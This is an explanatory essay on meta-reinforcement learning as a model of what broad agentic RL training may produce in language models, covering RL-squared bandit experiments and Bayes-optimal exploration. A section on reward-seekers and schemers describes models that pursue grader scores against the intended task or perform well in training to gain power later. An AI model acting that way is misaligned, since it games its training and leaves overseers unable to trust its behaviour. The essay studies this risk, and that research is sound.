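# Meta-reinforcement learning as a model of what broad agentic training produces in language models

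## The question and the terms it needs

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program tries actions, a scoring rule turns the results into numbers, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring actions more common. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) applies RL to a family of related tasks to produce a program that can itself learn a new task by trial and error. Much of the early work used small neural networks and simple games. Since 2024, AI companies have used RL on a large scale to train language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, on tasks ranging from repairing software to filling in spreadsheets. Some researchers suspect that this broad training also teaches a language model to learn new tasks by trial and error, and gives it a general drive to find out what each task rewards and to get it.

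### Reinforcement learning

In an RL problem, an agent interacts with an environment. At each step the agent observes a state and picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and produces a reward, which is a single number. The rule by which the agent picks actions is its policy. In current systems the policy is a neural network, whose weights (its adjustable numbers) determine which action it favours in each state. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less.

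The standard formal description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a list of seven things:

$$M = (\mathbb{A}, \mathbb{S}, R, \gamma, \mathbb{T}, \mu, h)$$

Here $\mathbb{A}$ is the set of actions, $\mathbb{S}$ the set of states, $R$ the reward function, and $\gamma$ the discount factor, which is between 0 and 1. The transition function $\mathbb{T}$ gives the probability of each next state given the present state and action. $\mu$ determines where episodes start, and $h$ how long they can run. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything from the past that still affects them.

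Their example is a racing game. The actions are steering, speed and braking, and the state is the picture of the track along with facts such as the car's speed. The reward is 1 at the finish line and 0 everywhere else. With discounting, the return of an episode is

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{h} \gamma^{t} r_{t+1}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a car that crosses the line on its 100th action gets a return of $0.99^{99}$, or about 0.37, and a car that needs 200 actions gets about 0.14. The agent is rewarded only for crossing the finish line, so the incentive to drive fast comes entirely from the discount. Training changes the weights to increase the expected return. Since no one supplies the right actions, the agent has to discover that braking late increases the return by sometimes braking late, and each attempt risks a slower lap. This is the trade-off between exploration and exploitation.

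### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Developers build one in stages, which *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University, documents for a model with 375 billion weights. In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token in 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. That stage used most of the computing power and gave the model most of its knowledge. The developers then continued with the same objective on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected data, which already included records of AI agents at work.

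The team then used RL to train a separate copy of the model in each of five domains: search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining to answer when appropriate. Each copy acted in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, a verifier scored the outcome, and the update reinforced the behaviour that had succeeded. Afterwards the team merged the five sets of weights into one and finished with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate demonstrations.

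*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a different order of training. NVIDIA pretrained the model on 20 trillion tokens, fine-tuned it on demonstrations, and then ran a single RL stage over a wide mix of reasoning, agentic, coding, safety and chat environments. A last stage transferred skills from more than ten specialised teacher models. NVIDIA's model trained on the whole mixture in one RL run, whereas each of the five K2-Horizon copies trained on one domain during RL. This difference matters for any argument from breadth, because such arguments depend on the task distribution, meaning the set of training tasks and how often training draws each one.

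Agentic RL is RL of a language model on multi-step tasks with tools, scored mainly by outcome. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at the startups that build the training material. In their account, an environment is the actions the model can take and the surroundings in which they take effect, such as a file system or a copy of a travel website. A task is a prompt plus a grader, which computes the reward. For a software repair, the grader may run a set of tests. For a question about the cheapest listing on the copied website, it compares the answer with the right one. When there is no clean check, another language model may mark the result against a list of criteria. Labs started with mathematics and coding and have since moved into office work such as expense reports and customer records. A single simulated spreadsheet program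 can support hundreds of tasks.

The terms from the racing game carry over. The policy is the language model, the state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and an episode is one attempt at a task. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) gives the usual objective:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

A task $x$ comes from the collection $\mathcal{D}$, the model $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ writes a transcript $y$, and the grader returns one score $r(x,y)$ at the end. In the simplest version, which *ReSyn* (2026) uses, the score is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. To raise $J$, the training algorithm follows its gradient, the direction in weight space along which the expected score climbs fastest. It estimates that direction by averaging, over many transcripts, a sum with one term for each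 token:

$$A_1 \nabla_\theta \log p_1 + A_2 \nabla_\theta \log p_2 + \cdots + A_T \nabla_\theta \log p_T$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model gave the $t$-th token of the transcript when writing it. The logarithm term is the change to the weights that would make that token more likely at that position. The advantage, $A_t$, sets the size and sign of that change. In GRPO, a common recipe, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

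If two attempts out of eight pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so every token in a passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and every token in a failing one about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This is why several people Barber and Denain interviewed want tasks that the model solves at least once in 64 or 128 tries. One suggested discarding a task once the pass rate reaches around 70%.

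### Where the reward goes

The score enters the gradient formula only through $A_t$, which the training algorithm computes after the attempts have ended and uses to change the weights. The probabilities the model assigns while it works depend on the task $x$ and the text so far, $y_{<t}$, neither of which contains the score. Sam Ringer's 2022 essay *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* describes reward as selecting among possible models. It compares RL to asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do, whereas people tend to picture RL as giving a dog a biscuit when it sits. After enough generations of breeding, the dogs sit on command without any of them having received a biscuit.

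This correctly describes the ordinary training set-up, with two qualifications. A designer can write the score into the model's input, as the classic meta-RL systems do. An ordinary environment also often reveals information about the score even when the score itself is hidden. For example, a coding agent that sees the visible tests fail has good evidence about the hidden ones.

Ringer also claims that a learned goal will obviously be something other than "get more reward", because the model never sees any reward. This claim is much less secure. A language model has read a great deal about tests, examiners and machine learning during pretraining, so it may be able to represent a grader whose output it never observes.

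### Learning with the weights fixed

Training changes a language model's behaviour by changing its weights. The behaviour can also change while the weights stay fixed, because the model computes each token from all the text already in front of it, which is called its context. If the context contains three dates rewritten in an odd format, followed by a fourth date, the model will usually rewrite the fourth in the same way. This is in-context learning. The network acts as a fixed program that takes the examples as input, so the new behaviour disappears when the examples are removed. The context window is the most text the model can take in at once. In *K2-Horizon*, it grew to 512,000 tokens over the middle stage of training, which is enough to hold a long record of attempts and failures.

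In-context reinforcement learning means that a model's later attempts improve because its context holds its earlier attempts and their results. For example, an agent calls a piece of software, gets an error message, and words the next call differently. RL on ordinary tasks doesn't guarantee much of this ability. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that agents trained by RL often struggle to explore and to adapt efficiently from trial and error.

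### Three claims

The suspicion about broad agentic training bundles together three claims, and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched.

One claim is that the model adapts within a task, meaning that its behaviour improves between the start and the end of the task while its weights stay fixed. An agent that rewords a failed call meets this definition, and the adaptation need not involve graders.

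Another is that the model infers what the task rewards, using the prompt, the files and the feedback to estimate what the grader will check. A coding agent might work out that the hidden tests probably include an empty input. Acting on that estimate could be harmless, since a program ought to handle empty input anyway.

The last is that the model wants the reward. Here "wants" means that the expected score steers the model's choices, so that when the score and the intended task conflict, the model pursues the score. This need not involve feelings. A model could adapt well and guess graders accurately without wanting the reward. Its competence might consist of many local skills, each of which works in its own environment without any thought about how the grader operates.

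A reward-seeker is a model that works out what the grader will score highly and acts to get that score. *Physics of RL*, an essay on how such models might emerge, defines the term loosely as a model that habitually reasons about wanting reward across a set of environments, whether for its own sake or as a means to something else. The hypothesis that training produces reward-seekers is appealing because, as Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains, reward is a simple goal and pursuing it takes no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. A schemer is a model that performs well in training as a means to a goal that reaches beyond the episode. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, reserves the word for models that do this to gain power later for themselves or other AIs, and treats models that value reward on the episode for its own sake as a separate class.

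A model that seeks high scores for their own sake and a schemer that seeks them as a means to something else can earn the same high scores in training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a 2026 essay, points out that this matching behaviour can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it. Training that teaches models to aim at scores in general also supplies one ingredient of scheming, because a schemer has to aim at a high score before it can use one for anything else. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* judges the family of models that includes pure score-seekers to be in many ways notably safer than classic schemers, but still a cause for substantial concern.

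### Two loops

Meta-RL replaces the single MDP with a distribution over many. Hoppmann and Scholz vary their racing game by making some tracks more slippery than others. The states, actions and reward stay the same, but the transition function differs, because the same turn of the wheel can send the car to a different place on a different track. A policy for all the tracks needs general knowledge, such as how to read the picture and when to brake, and must also identify which track it is on.

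Suppose the car drives three laps on one track before moving to another, and the network keeps its memory from lap to lap. Each lap is an episode, and the three laps on one track make up a trial. The network's input does not include the road's grip. Over three laps, a network that brakes hard at the first bend, detects the skid and corrects for it will usually beat one that always drives as if the road were dry. So an RL algorithm that adjusts the weights over thousands of tracks, and counts the reward from all three laps, will tend to produce a network that tests the road and adjusts its driving. The best-known method of this kind is RL-squared, which trains a network with memory on such trials.

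The outer loop is the slow adjustment of weights over many tracks. The inner loop is the fast adjustment on a single track, which happens in the network's activity while the weights stay fixed. The procedure the network runs in the inner loop is the learned learner. In the slippery-road game, this procedure adapts only to the road, because crossing the line always earns reward. If some tracks rewarded speed and others rewarded saving fuel, and the input did not show which, the inner loop would also have to learn the reward function.

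Researchers describe meta-reinforcement learning as an outer learner that trains an inner learner. The outer learner is the RL algorithm, which updates the network's weights based on its scores across the task distribution. The inner learner is the process by which the trained network improves within an unfamiliar task, such as between its first and third laps on a new track.

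## How reinforcement learning trains a network to become a learner

In November 2016, two groups trained networks with memory on long series of related tasks and found that the networks could then learn a new task with their weights fixed. Duan, Schulman and colleagues at Berkeley and OpenAI introduced their version in *RL²* (2016). Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind described nearly the same method in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (2016) and called it deep meta-reinforcement learning.

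Both groups used recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Researchers already knew that such a network could learn with fixed weights if given the correct answers. Wang and colleagues credit this finding to Sepp Hochreiter and two co-authors, who in 2001 trained a recurrent network on many related prediction problems. At each step the network also received the correct answer to the previous step, and after training it could improve on a new problem without any weight changes. RL doesn't provide correct answers, so the 2016 groups gave the network its last action and the reward that followed.

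### A trial, step by step

RL-squared training repeats the following procedure:

1. The trainer draws a task from the task distribution and resets the network's hidden state.
2. At each step the network receives the current state, its own last action, the reward which that action earned, and a termination flag. The flag is 1 if an episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. Placeholder values fill the gaps at the very first step.
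3. The network combines these inputs with its hidden state to compute a new hidden state, which determines a probability for each action. The network samples an action and the environment responds.
4. When an episode ends, the environment goes back to a starting state but the network keeps its hidden state. The trial ends after $n$ episodes on the same task.
5. The trainer clears the hidden state and draws another task. After a batch of trials, an RL algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward per trial.

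In symbols, with $m_t$ for the hidden state (the network's memory) and $d_t$ for the termination flag, each step is

$$m_t = f_\theta(s_t,\, a_{t-1},\, r_t,\, d_t,\, m_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid m_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, and the inner loop is the change in $m_t$ from step to step. The outer loop needs no special machinery. Duan and colleagues used TRPO, a general-purpose RL algorithm, and Wang and colleagues used another called advantage actor-critic. What differs from ordinary RL is the quantity that the algorithm maximises:

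$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,\, M}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{nh-1} \gamma^{t}\, r_{t+1}\right]$$

Here $p(M)$ is the task distribution, and the sum runs over all $n$ episodes of $h$ steps each, straight across the boundaries between them.

A small example shows why maximising this sum produces adaptation. A bandit is a task with several levers, called arms, each of which gives a reward with its own unknown probability. Each pull is a complete episode, and 100 pulls of the same bandit make a trial. Suppose training uses just two bandits, equally often. In one, the left arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the right arm with probability 0.1. In the other, the probabilities are swapped.

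A policy that ignores its history averages 0.5 per pull whichever arm it prefers, or 50 over the trial. Another policy pulls the left arm once, then stays there if it gets a reward and switches permanently to the right arm if it doesn't. It settles on the better arm 90% of the time and earns an average of 0.82 on each of the remaining 99 pulls, or about 82 in all. The weights are the same for both bandits, so a network can get from 50 to 82 only if its hidden state records the result of the first pull and its later actions depend on that record. Weights that produce this behavior earn more reward, so the outer loop moves the network's weights toward them.

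The argument depends on the tasks requiring different behaviour. If the left arm were better in every training bandit, always pulling left would get the maximum reward, and training would not push the network to become a learner.

It also depends on which episodes the sum covers. If the trainer counted only the first episode, a network would gain nothing from gathering information that is useful in the second. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes a variant that leaves the first $K$ episodes out of the sum, so the network can take more risks early on without lowering its total. RL-squared sets $K$ to zero and counts every reward from the first step, so exploration helps only if it leads to more reward later than it loses at first.

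### How good the learned learners were

Duan and colleagues trained networks on bandits with payout probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and compared the networks with algorithms designed for this problem. Thompson sampling draws a payout probability for each arm from a distribution based on the results so far, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. UCB1 adds a bonus to each arm's average payout so far, with a larger bonus for arms it has pulled less, and pulls the arm with the highest total. The Gittins index gives each arm a number that combines its expected payout with the value of learning more about it. Always pulling the arm with the highest index maximizes expected reward in an endless game with discounted rewards. The table gives total reward per trial, averaged over 1,000 bandits.

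| Arms and pulls | Random | Thompson | UCB1 | Gittins | RL-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 100 pulls | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL-squared could slightly outperform the Gittins index in short games because these games stop after a fixed number of pulls, while the index is designed for games that never end. In the largest game it did clearly worse, with an improvement over random play about 88% as large as the index's.

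To find the cause, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate recorded runs of the Gittins strategy. The trained network matched Gittins on new bandits. The network could therefore run a better learning algorithm than the one RL had found, so the outer loop was the bottleneck.

The pattern was similar on randomly generated decision processes with 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode. With 10 episodes per trial, RL-squared averaged 156.2 and the best hand-designed method averaged 150.2. With 100 episodes, the averages were 1,913.7 and 1,973.9. Duan and colleagues suggest that RL-squared did better in the shorter trials because it committed to a strategy sooner. Ten episodes give only 100 observations of a process with 50 state-action pairs, which is too few to estimate it well, so a method that explores as if the trial were much longer wastes steps. RL-squared was trained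 on trials of exactly 10 episodes and could fit its exploration to that length.

A maze experiment tested memory across episodes more directly. The network saw only images from inside a randomly generated maze and had two episodes to find a target that stayed in the same place. Successful runs took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. The improvement was imperfect because the network sometimes failed to retain the target's location and searched for it again. Results also varied greatly with the random starting weights, which again suggests that the outer loop is the unreliable part.

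### One trial in a frozen network

Wang and colleagues trained a smaller network, with 48 memory units, on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each. (They call each 100-pull game an episode; here it is called a trial.) They then froze the weights by setting the learning rate to zero and tested the network on 300 new bandits. Its regret, the expected reward lost by not always pulling the better arm, was lower than that of Thompson sampling and UCB but higher than that of the Gittins index. These results average the best five of 100 training configurations, chosen on one half of the test bandits and scored on the other, so they show what the method can achieve, not what a typical run produces.

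Suppose the frozen network plays a single game in which the left arm gives a reward with probability 0.25 and the right arm with probability 0.75. On the first pull, the network has no information about the arms. If it tries left and gets nothing, its next input contains "left", a reward of 0 and the number of the pull. If it then tries right and gets 1, the following input contains "right" and a reward of 1.

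An ideal player who knows that payout probabilities are uniform would estimate each arm's probability as $(w+1)/(k+2)$ after $w$ wins in $k$ pulls. After one loss on left and one win on right, the estimates are 1/3 for left and 2/3 for right, and the probability that right is the better arm is 5/6. That is enough to favour right but not to abandon left. If the third pull, on right, pays nothing, the estimate for right falls to 1/2 and another test of left looks more attractive. The network isn't given this formula, but to play well it needs a hidden state that changes after each pull and shifts the action probabilities in roughly the same way.

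The network is an LSTM, a recurrent design that copies its stored values forward unless something changes them. Its memory follows the rule

$$c_t = f_t \circ c_{t-1} + i_t \circ \tilde{c}_t$$

where $c_t$ is the list of stored values, $\tilde{c}_t$ is a list of candidate new values, and $\circ$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ contain numbers between 0 and 1, which set how much of the old value to keep and how much of the new one to add. Since the gates and the candidates all depend on the last action and reward, the same fixed weights change the memory differently after a win and after a loss. This is how a network with frozen weights can learn.

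Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), who propose a similar mechanism for the brain, plotted the choices of such a frozen network pull by pull. The network tried both arms and then settled on the better one when the payout probabilities were 0.25 and 0.75. It took longer to settle when they were 0.6 and 0.4, as it should, because those arms are harder to tell apart.

*What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) presents evidence that the information the hidden state carries from one episode to the next acts as a belief about which task the network is facing. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter test in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*. They trained one set of networks to translate the hidden state into an ideal player's belief and another to translate the belief back into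 the hidden state. The first translation worked well, but it did so even for an untrained recurrent network, because the hidden state retains a jumbled record of everything that has happened. The reverse translation was poor even after training. So the trained network's hidden state contains a belief about the task, along with details of the history that an ideal player would discard.

### What the network needs to see

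Wang and colleagues tested how much the network depends on seeing its reward by removing that input and leaving the rest of the training unchanged. The network then performed at chance on every bandit task.

In a bandit task, the network must receive its payouts as input. Only the payouts distinguish one bandit from another, so without them the network has nothing to adapt to, however well the outer loop trains it. In the slippery-road game, by contrast, the skid alone reveals that the road is slippery. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick also point out that any signal robustly correlated with reward could replace the reward as input, such as the taste of juice for a monkey that has earned some.

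These experiments show that a network can infer from its rewards which action yields reward. They cannot show whether the network pursues the reward input itself, because the reward it received as input always equaled the reward the outer loop used for training.

### The learner takes the shape of its training tasks

Hand-designed bandit algorithms assume little about the arms, whereas a network trained by meta-reinforcement learning can exploit any regularity that its training tasks share. Several of the DeepMind experiments test whether it does.

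In one set of two-armed bandits, the two payout probabilities always added up to 1, so a win on the left arm was also evidence against the right arm. UCB and Thompson sampling treat the arms separately and don't use this information. Networks trained on linked arms performed about as well as the Gittins index on these bandits, and better than networks trained on independent arms. But they did worse than the other networks when the arms were independent, because they still treated a win on one arm as evidence against the other.

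Transfer of the learned algorithm also depended on the training tasks. Networks trained on easy linked bandits, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, still did well when the probabilities could take any value from 0 to 1. Networks trained only on hard ones, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, transferred relatively poorly to the other linked bandits.

In another experiment, the network could give up some immediate reward to get information. It had five pulls on a bandit with 11 arms. Nine arms gave a reward of 1, and one target arm, placed at random in each trial, gave 5. The eleventh arm gave between 0.1 and 1, always one tenth of the target's number, so a reward of 0.3 meant that arm 3 was the target. Pulling the eleventh arm first earns 0.55 on average, against 1.4 for a random pull among the other ten, but it reveals the target. Pulling the target four times then brings the expected total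 to 20.55, while searching the other ten arms one by one earns about 11. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and then pulled the target for the remaining four. Thompson sampling and UCB cannot use the link between the eleventh arm's reward and the target's position.

This result depended on how Wang and colleagues encoded the reward, with a separate input for each possible payout. When Kuo and colleagues repeated the task without this structured input, RL-squared did worse. The network learned to pull the informative arm first but did not consistently use what that pull revealed. Reward alone was a weak signal for teaching the network what to remember. When Kuo and colleagues added a component trained to predict upcoming observations and rewards, and let it shape the memory in place of the RL signal, the network reached the optimal strategy.

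The learned algorithm can also adjust how fast it learns. In a third bandit experiment, the payout probabilities drifted slowly in some trials and quickly in others, and only the network's own results indicated which kind of trial it was in. Recent results should count for more in fast-changing trials, because old evidence goes out of date sooner. Wang and colleagues fitted a standard learning rule to the network's choices and found higher learning rates in those trials. The network also achieved lower regret than the best fixed-rate version of that rule. In similar simulations from 2018, the inner loop's learning rates were orders of magnitude larger than the outer loop's, which was 0.00005.

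The two-step task comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to distinguish two kinds of learning. A model-free learner repeats actions that were followed by reward. A model-based learner also knows where its actions lead and uses that knowledge to plan. Action 1 leads to room A 75% of the time and to room B otherwise, and action 2 does the reverse. One room gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the better room changes from trial to trial.

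A reward after an unlikely transition distinguishes model-free from model-based learning. Suppose the learner picks action 2, which rarely leads to room A, but lands there and gets a reward. A model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat action 2, while a model-based learner switches to action 1 because it leads to room A more often. The network switched to action 1, even though a model-free algorithm had trained its weights.

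This is weaker evidence of planning than it appears. The transition probabilities stayed the same throughout training, so the network could have learned a fixed association, such as choosing action 1 whenever room A has just given a reward. Wang and colleagues note that a model-free system with a suitable representation of the situation can produce the same behaviour, and they suspect this is how their network worked. The result does show that the inner algorithm can behave quite differently from the outer algorithm that produced it.

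A learner fitted to its training tasks may fail on others. Beck and colleagues contrast RL-squared with MAML, a meta-learning method whose outer loop learns only the starting weights and whose inner loop adjusts them with a hand-written gradient update. In principle, and under certain conditions, this update lets a MAML agent learn tasks from outside the training distribution, whereas RL-squared has no such built-in procedure. But in results that Hoppmann and Scholz review, RL-squared adapted better than MAML to unfamiliar versions of a simulated running task, scoring around −150 against −400 at best.

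RL-squared is now mainly a baseline, and it performed poorly on simulated locomotion and robot-arm tasks. Researchers have since added components that explicitly infer the task, as in VariBAD, and have replaced the recurrent network with a transformer. Hoppmann and Scholz trace this line of work to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent.

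## Why the best inner learner explores

The networks in the bandit experiments came close to the best hand-designed algorithms and sometimes beat them. For any task distribution, the reward that the outer loop maximises is highest for the best possible learner, which follows the Bayes-adaptive policy. This policy earns the most expected reward when the task is uncertain, taking into account what each action would reveal.

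### Beliefs as part of the state

Suppose a game has two arms. Arm A gives an average reward of 0.6 per pull in every task. Arm B gives a reward of 1 or 0, and its chance of giving 1 is 0.9 in half of the tasks and 0.1 in the other half. The player cannot see which kind of task it faces.

That probability is the player's belief. In general, a belief $b$ gives a probability to every task $M$ in the distribution, based on everything that has happened in the trial so far. After the player takes action $a$ in state $s$ and sees the next state $s'$ and reward $r$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

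$$b'(M) = \frac{b(M)\,P_M(s', r \mid s, a)}{\sum_{M'} b(M')\,P_{M'}(s', r \mid s, a)}$$

Here $P_M(s', r \mid s, a)$ is the probability that task $M$ gives reward $r$ and moves to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. If the first pull of B gives a reward, the numerator is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for a good B and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for a bad B, so the belief that B is good rises to 0.9. If the pull gives no reward, the belief falls to 0.1.

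The state and the belief together contain everything from the past that matters for future rewards. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, build on a standard construction, the Bayes-adaptive decision process, which treats the pair $(s, b)$ as the state of a single new MDP. The original problem had a hidden part, the identity of the task. The new one has none, so in principle a planner can solve it by working backwards from the end of the trial. With $k$ steps left, the most that any policy can expect to earn is

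$$V_k(s, b) = \max_a \sum_{s',\, r} P(s', r \mid s, a, b)\,\big[\, r + \gamma V_{k-1}(s', b')\,\big], \qquad V_0 = 0$$

where $P(s', r \mid s, a, b) = \sum_M b(M)\,P_M(s', r \mid s, a)$ is the response averaged over the belief.

An action can add to this value through the reward $r$ or through the new belief $b'$, which may allow better choices later. The equation contains no separate bonus for curiosity, so information has value only through the later rewards it makes possible, and it has none on the last step.

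### When trying the uncertain arm pays

If the trial is a single pull, A's expected reward is 0.6 and B's is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the best policy pulls A.

With more pulls, the player can try B once, stay with it if it pays, and otherwise switch to A for the rest of the trial. The first pull still earns 0.5 on average. Half the time B pays, and each further pull of B then earns 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 on average. The other half, the player switches to A and earns 0.6 per pull. Each later pull therefore earns 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.71 on average, and the total over $T$ pulls is $0.5 + 0.71(T-1)$, compared with $0.6T$ for always pulling A.

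| Pulls in the trial | Always A | Try B once, then commit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 6.89 |
| 100 | 60.00 | 70.79 |

Exploring does worse with one pull and better with two or more. The margin at two pulls is so small that a discount factor of 0.9 reverses it, with exploring at 1.139 against 1.14. From three pulls on, the Bayes-adaptive policy does slightly better than either column because it keeps updating its belief. If B succeeds and then fails, the belief is back at 0.5 with one pull left, so the policy returns to A. This raises the three-pull total from 1.92 to 1.929.

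The arms and the prior are the same in every row, so whether B is worth trying depends only on how many later pulls the objective counts. If the trainer scored each pull separately, or wiped the network's memory between pulls, "always A" would be the best policy on this task distribution. Even the optimal policy can stop exploring while it is still uncertain about B. If B fails on the first pull of a three-pull trial, the policy pulls A twice, although B still has a one-in-ten chance of being the good arm.

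### Why the outer loop's objective has this optimum

The outer loop's objective, the expected reward per trial, is a sum over tasks and over possible trials:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_M p(M) \sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau \mid M)\, G(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is the complete record of a trial and $G(\tau)$ its total discounted reward. Leaving aside the starting state, the probability of a record is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the task's responses:

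$$P_\pi(\tau \mid M) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; P_M(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The policy depends only on the history $h_t$, so its terms are the same for every task and factor out of the sum over $M$. This leaves the probability of the task's responses, averaged over the task distribution. By the chain rule of probability, that average is $\prod_t P(s_{t+1}, r_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, b_t)$, where $b_t$ is the belief after the history $h_t$. Each factor is the transition rule of the Bayes-adaptive process, so $J(\pi)$ equals the policy's expected return in that process, and the policy that solves the value equation maximises $J$.

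The network can learn this policy without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains that outcomes in the training samples already occur in the proportions Bayes' rule predicts. Suppose the first pull of B paid in 1,000 training trials of the two-armed game. B is the good kind in about 900 of those trials, and a second pull of B pays in about 820 of the 1,000. A network that fits the average outcome after this opening will therefore learn the value 0.82, which is the probability Bayes' rule gives.

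Ortega and colleagues illustrated this with a small recurrent network that learned to predict tosses of coins with unknown bias. An ideal predictor needs only the counts of heads and tails, so "heads, tails" and "tails, heads" lead it to the same internal state. When they plotted the trained network's memory states in two dimensions, they saw nearly the same lattice as the table of counts.

The training signal determines which learner is optimal. If the trainer instead teaches the network to copy an expert who knows the task, the optimum is Thompson sampling. In the game above, that learner pulls B on its first move half the time, because B is the better arm in half the tasks. It does so even when there is only one pull, and then earns 0.55 on average, compared with 0.6 for pulling A.

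### Comparing trained networks with the optimum

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, with 20 steps per trial. The tasks were simple enough for them to compute the optimal agent. They first compared behaviour. In the prediction tasks, they measured how far the network's probabilities were from the ideal ones. In the bandits, they compared the rewards earned, because several policies can be equally good. Over ten training runs per task, the trained networks were virtually indistinguishable from the optimal agents on both measures. Wang and colleagues' networks had fallen short of the Gittins index, but they had played longer games with a much smaller memory.

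Mikulik and colleagues then compared the internal computations of the network and the optimal agent. They gave both the same history, reduced the network's memory to as many dimensions as the optimal agent's record (two to four), and trained a small translator between the reduced memory and the record. They put each translated state into the other agent and checked whether its output matched.

Translation from the network to the optimal agent worked well for both states and outputs. In the other direction, the outputs did not always match. Kuo and colleagues later found the same asymmetry. Matching states alone is weak evidence here too, since the states of untrained bandit networks also matched.

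Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, using transformers, the architecture behind language models. They trained the models to predict the best arm from a record of pulls, which in theory should produce a generalised form of Thompson sampling. Any such sampler must, first, give the same action probabilities for records with the same counts and totals per arm. Second, its current probabilities must equal the average of its future ones over the continuations the model itself predicts. The two-armed game has this second property, since one pull of B moves the belief from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance, and the average is still 0.5.

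The transformers failed nearly every test, even when their rewards closely tracked those of Thompson sampling. With 5,000 samples per test, small deviations are enough to fail, so the results show that the deviations are systematic but give little information about their size. A model can therefore earn near-optimal reward with an inner algorithm that is not exactly Bayesian.

### Building the belief into the network

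RL-squared leaves the network to form a belief in its hidden state. VariBAD trains one explicitly. A recurrent encoder reads the trial so far and outputs a mean and a variance for a short list of numbers, $m$, that stands for the task. This distribution, $q_t(m)$, is the belief after $t$ steps. The policy receives it along with the state. During training, a decoder has to predict the whole trial from $m$, including the part that has not happened yet, and the encoder and decoder maximise

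$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim q_t}\big[\log p(\tau \mid m)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_t \,\|\, q_{t-1}\big)$$

The first term favours beliefs that predict the trial well. The second measures how far the belief has moved since the previous step and penalises changes that do not improve the predictions.

Zintgraf and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 cells with a hidden goal, in episodes of 15 steps. The optimal policy searches the possible cells systematically, and from the second episode on it does as well as a player who knows the goal. Posterior sampling, which extends Thompson sampling to such tasks, guesses a goal, walks there by the shortest route and guesses again. It revisits cells and needs six episodes to match that player. VariBAD matched the player by the third episode. Its decoder also showed the agent's belief, with the predicted chance of reward dropping to zero for each visited cell.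 The variance of $m$ collapsed once the agent found the goal.

On four simulated running and walking tasks, VariBAD and RL-squared were the only methods that adapted within the first episode. RL-squared learned more slowly and less stably than VariBAD.

### When training stops short of the optimum

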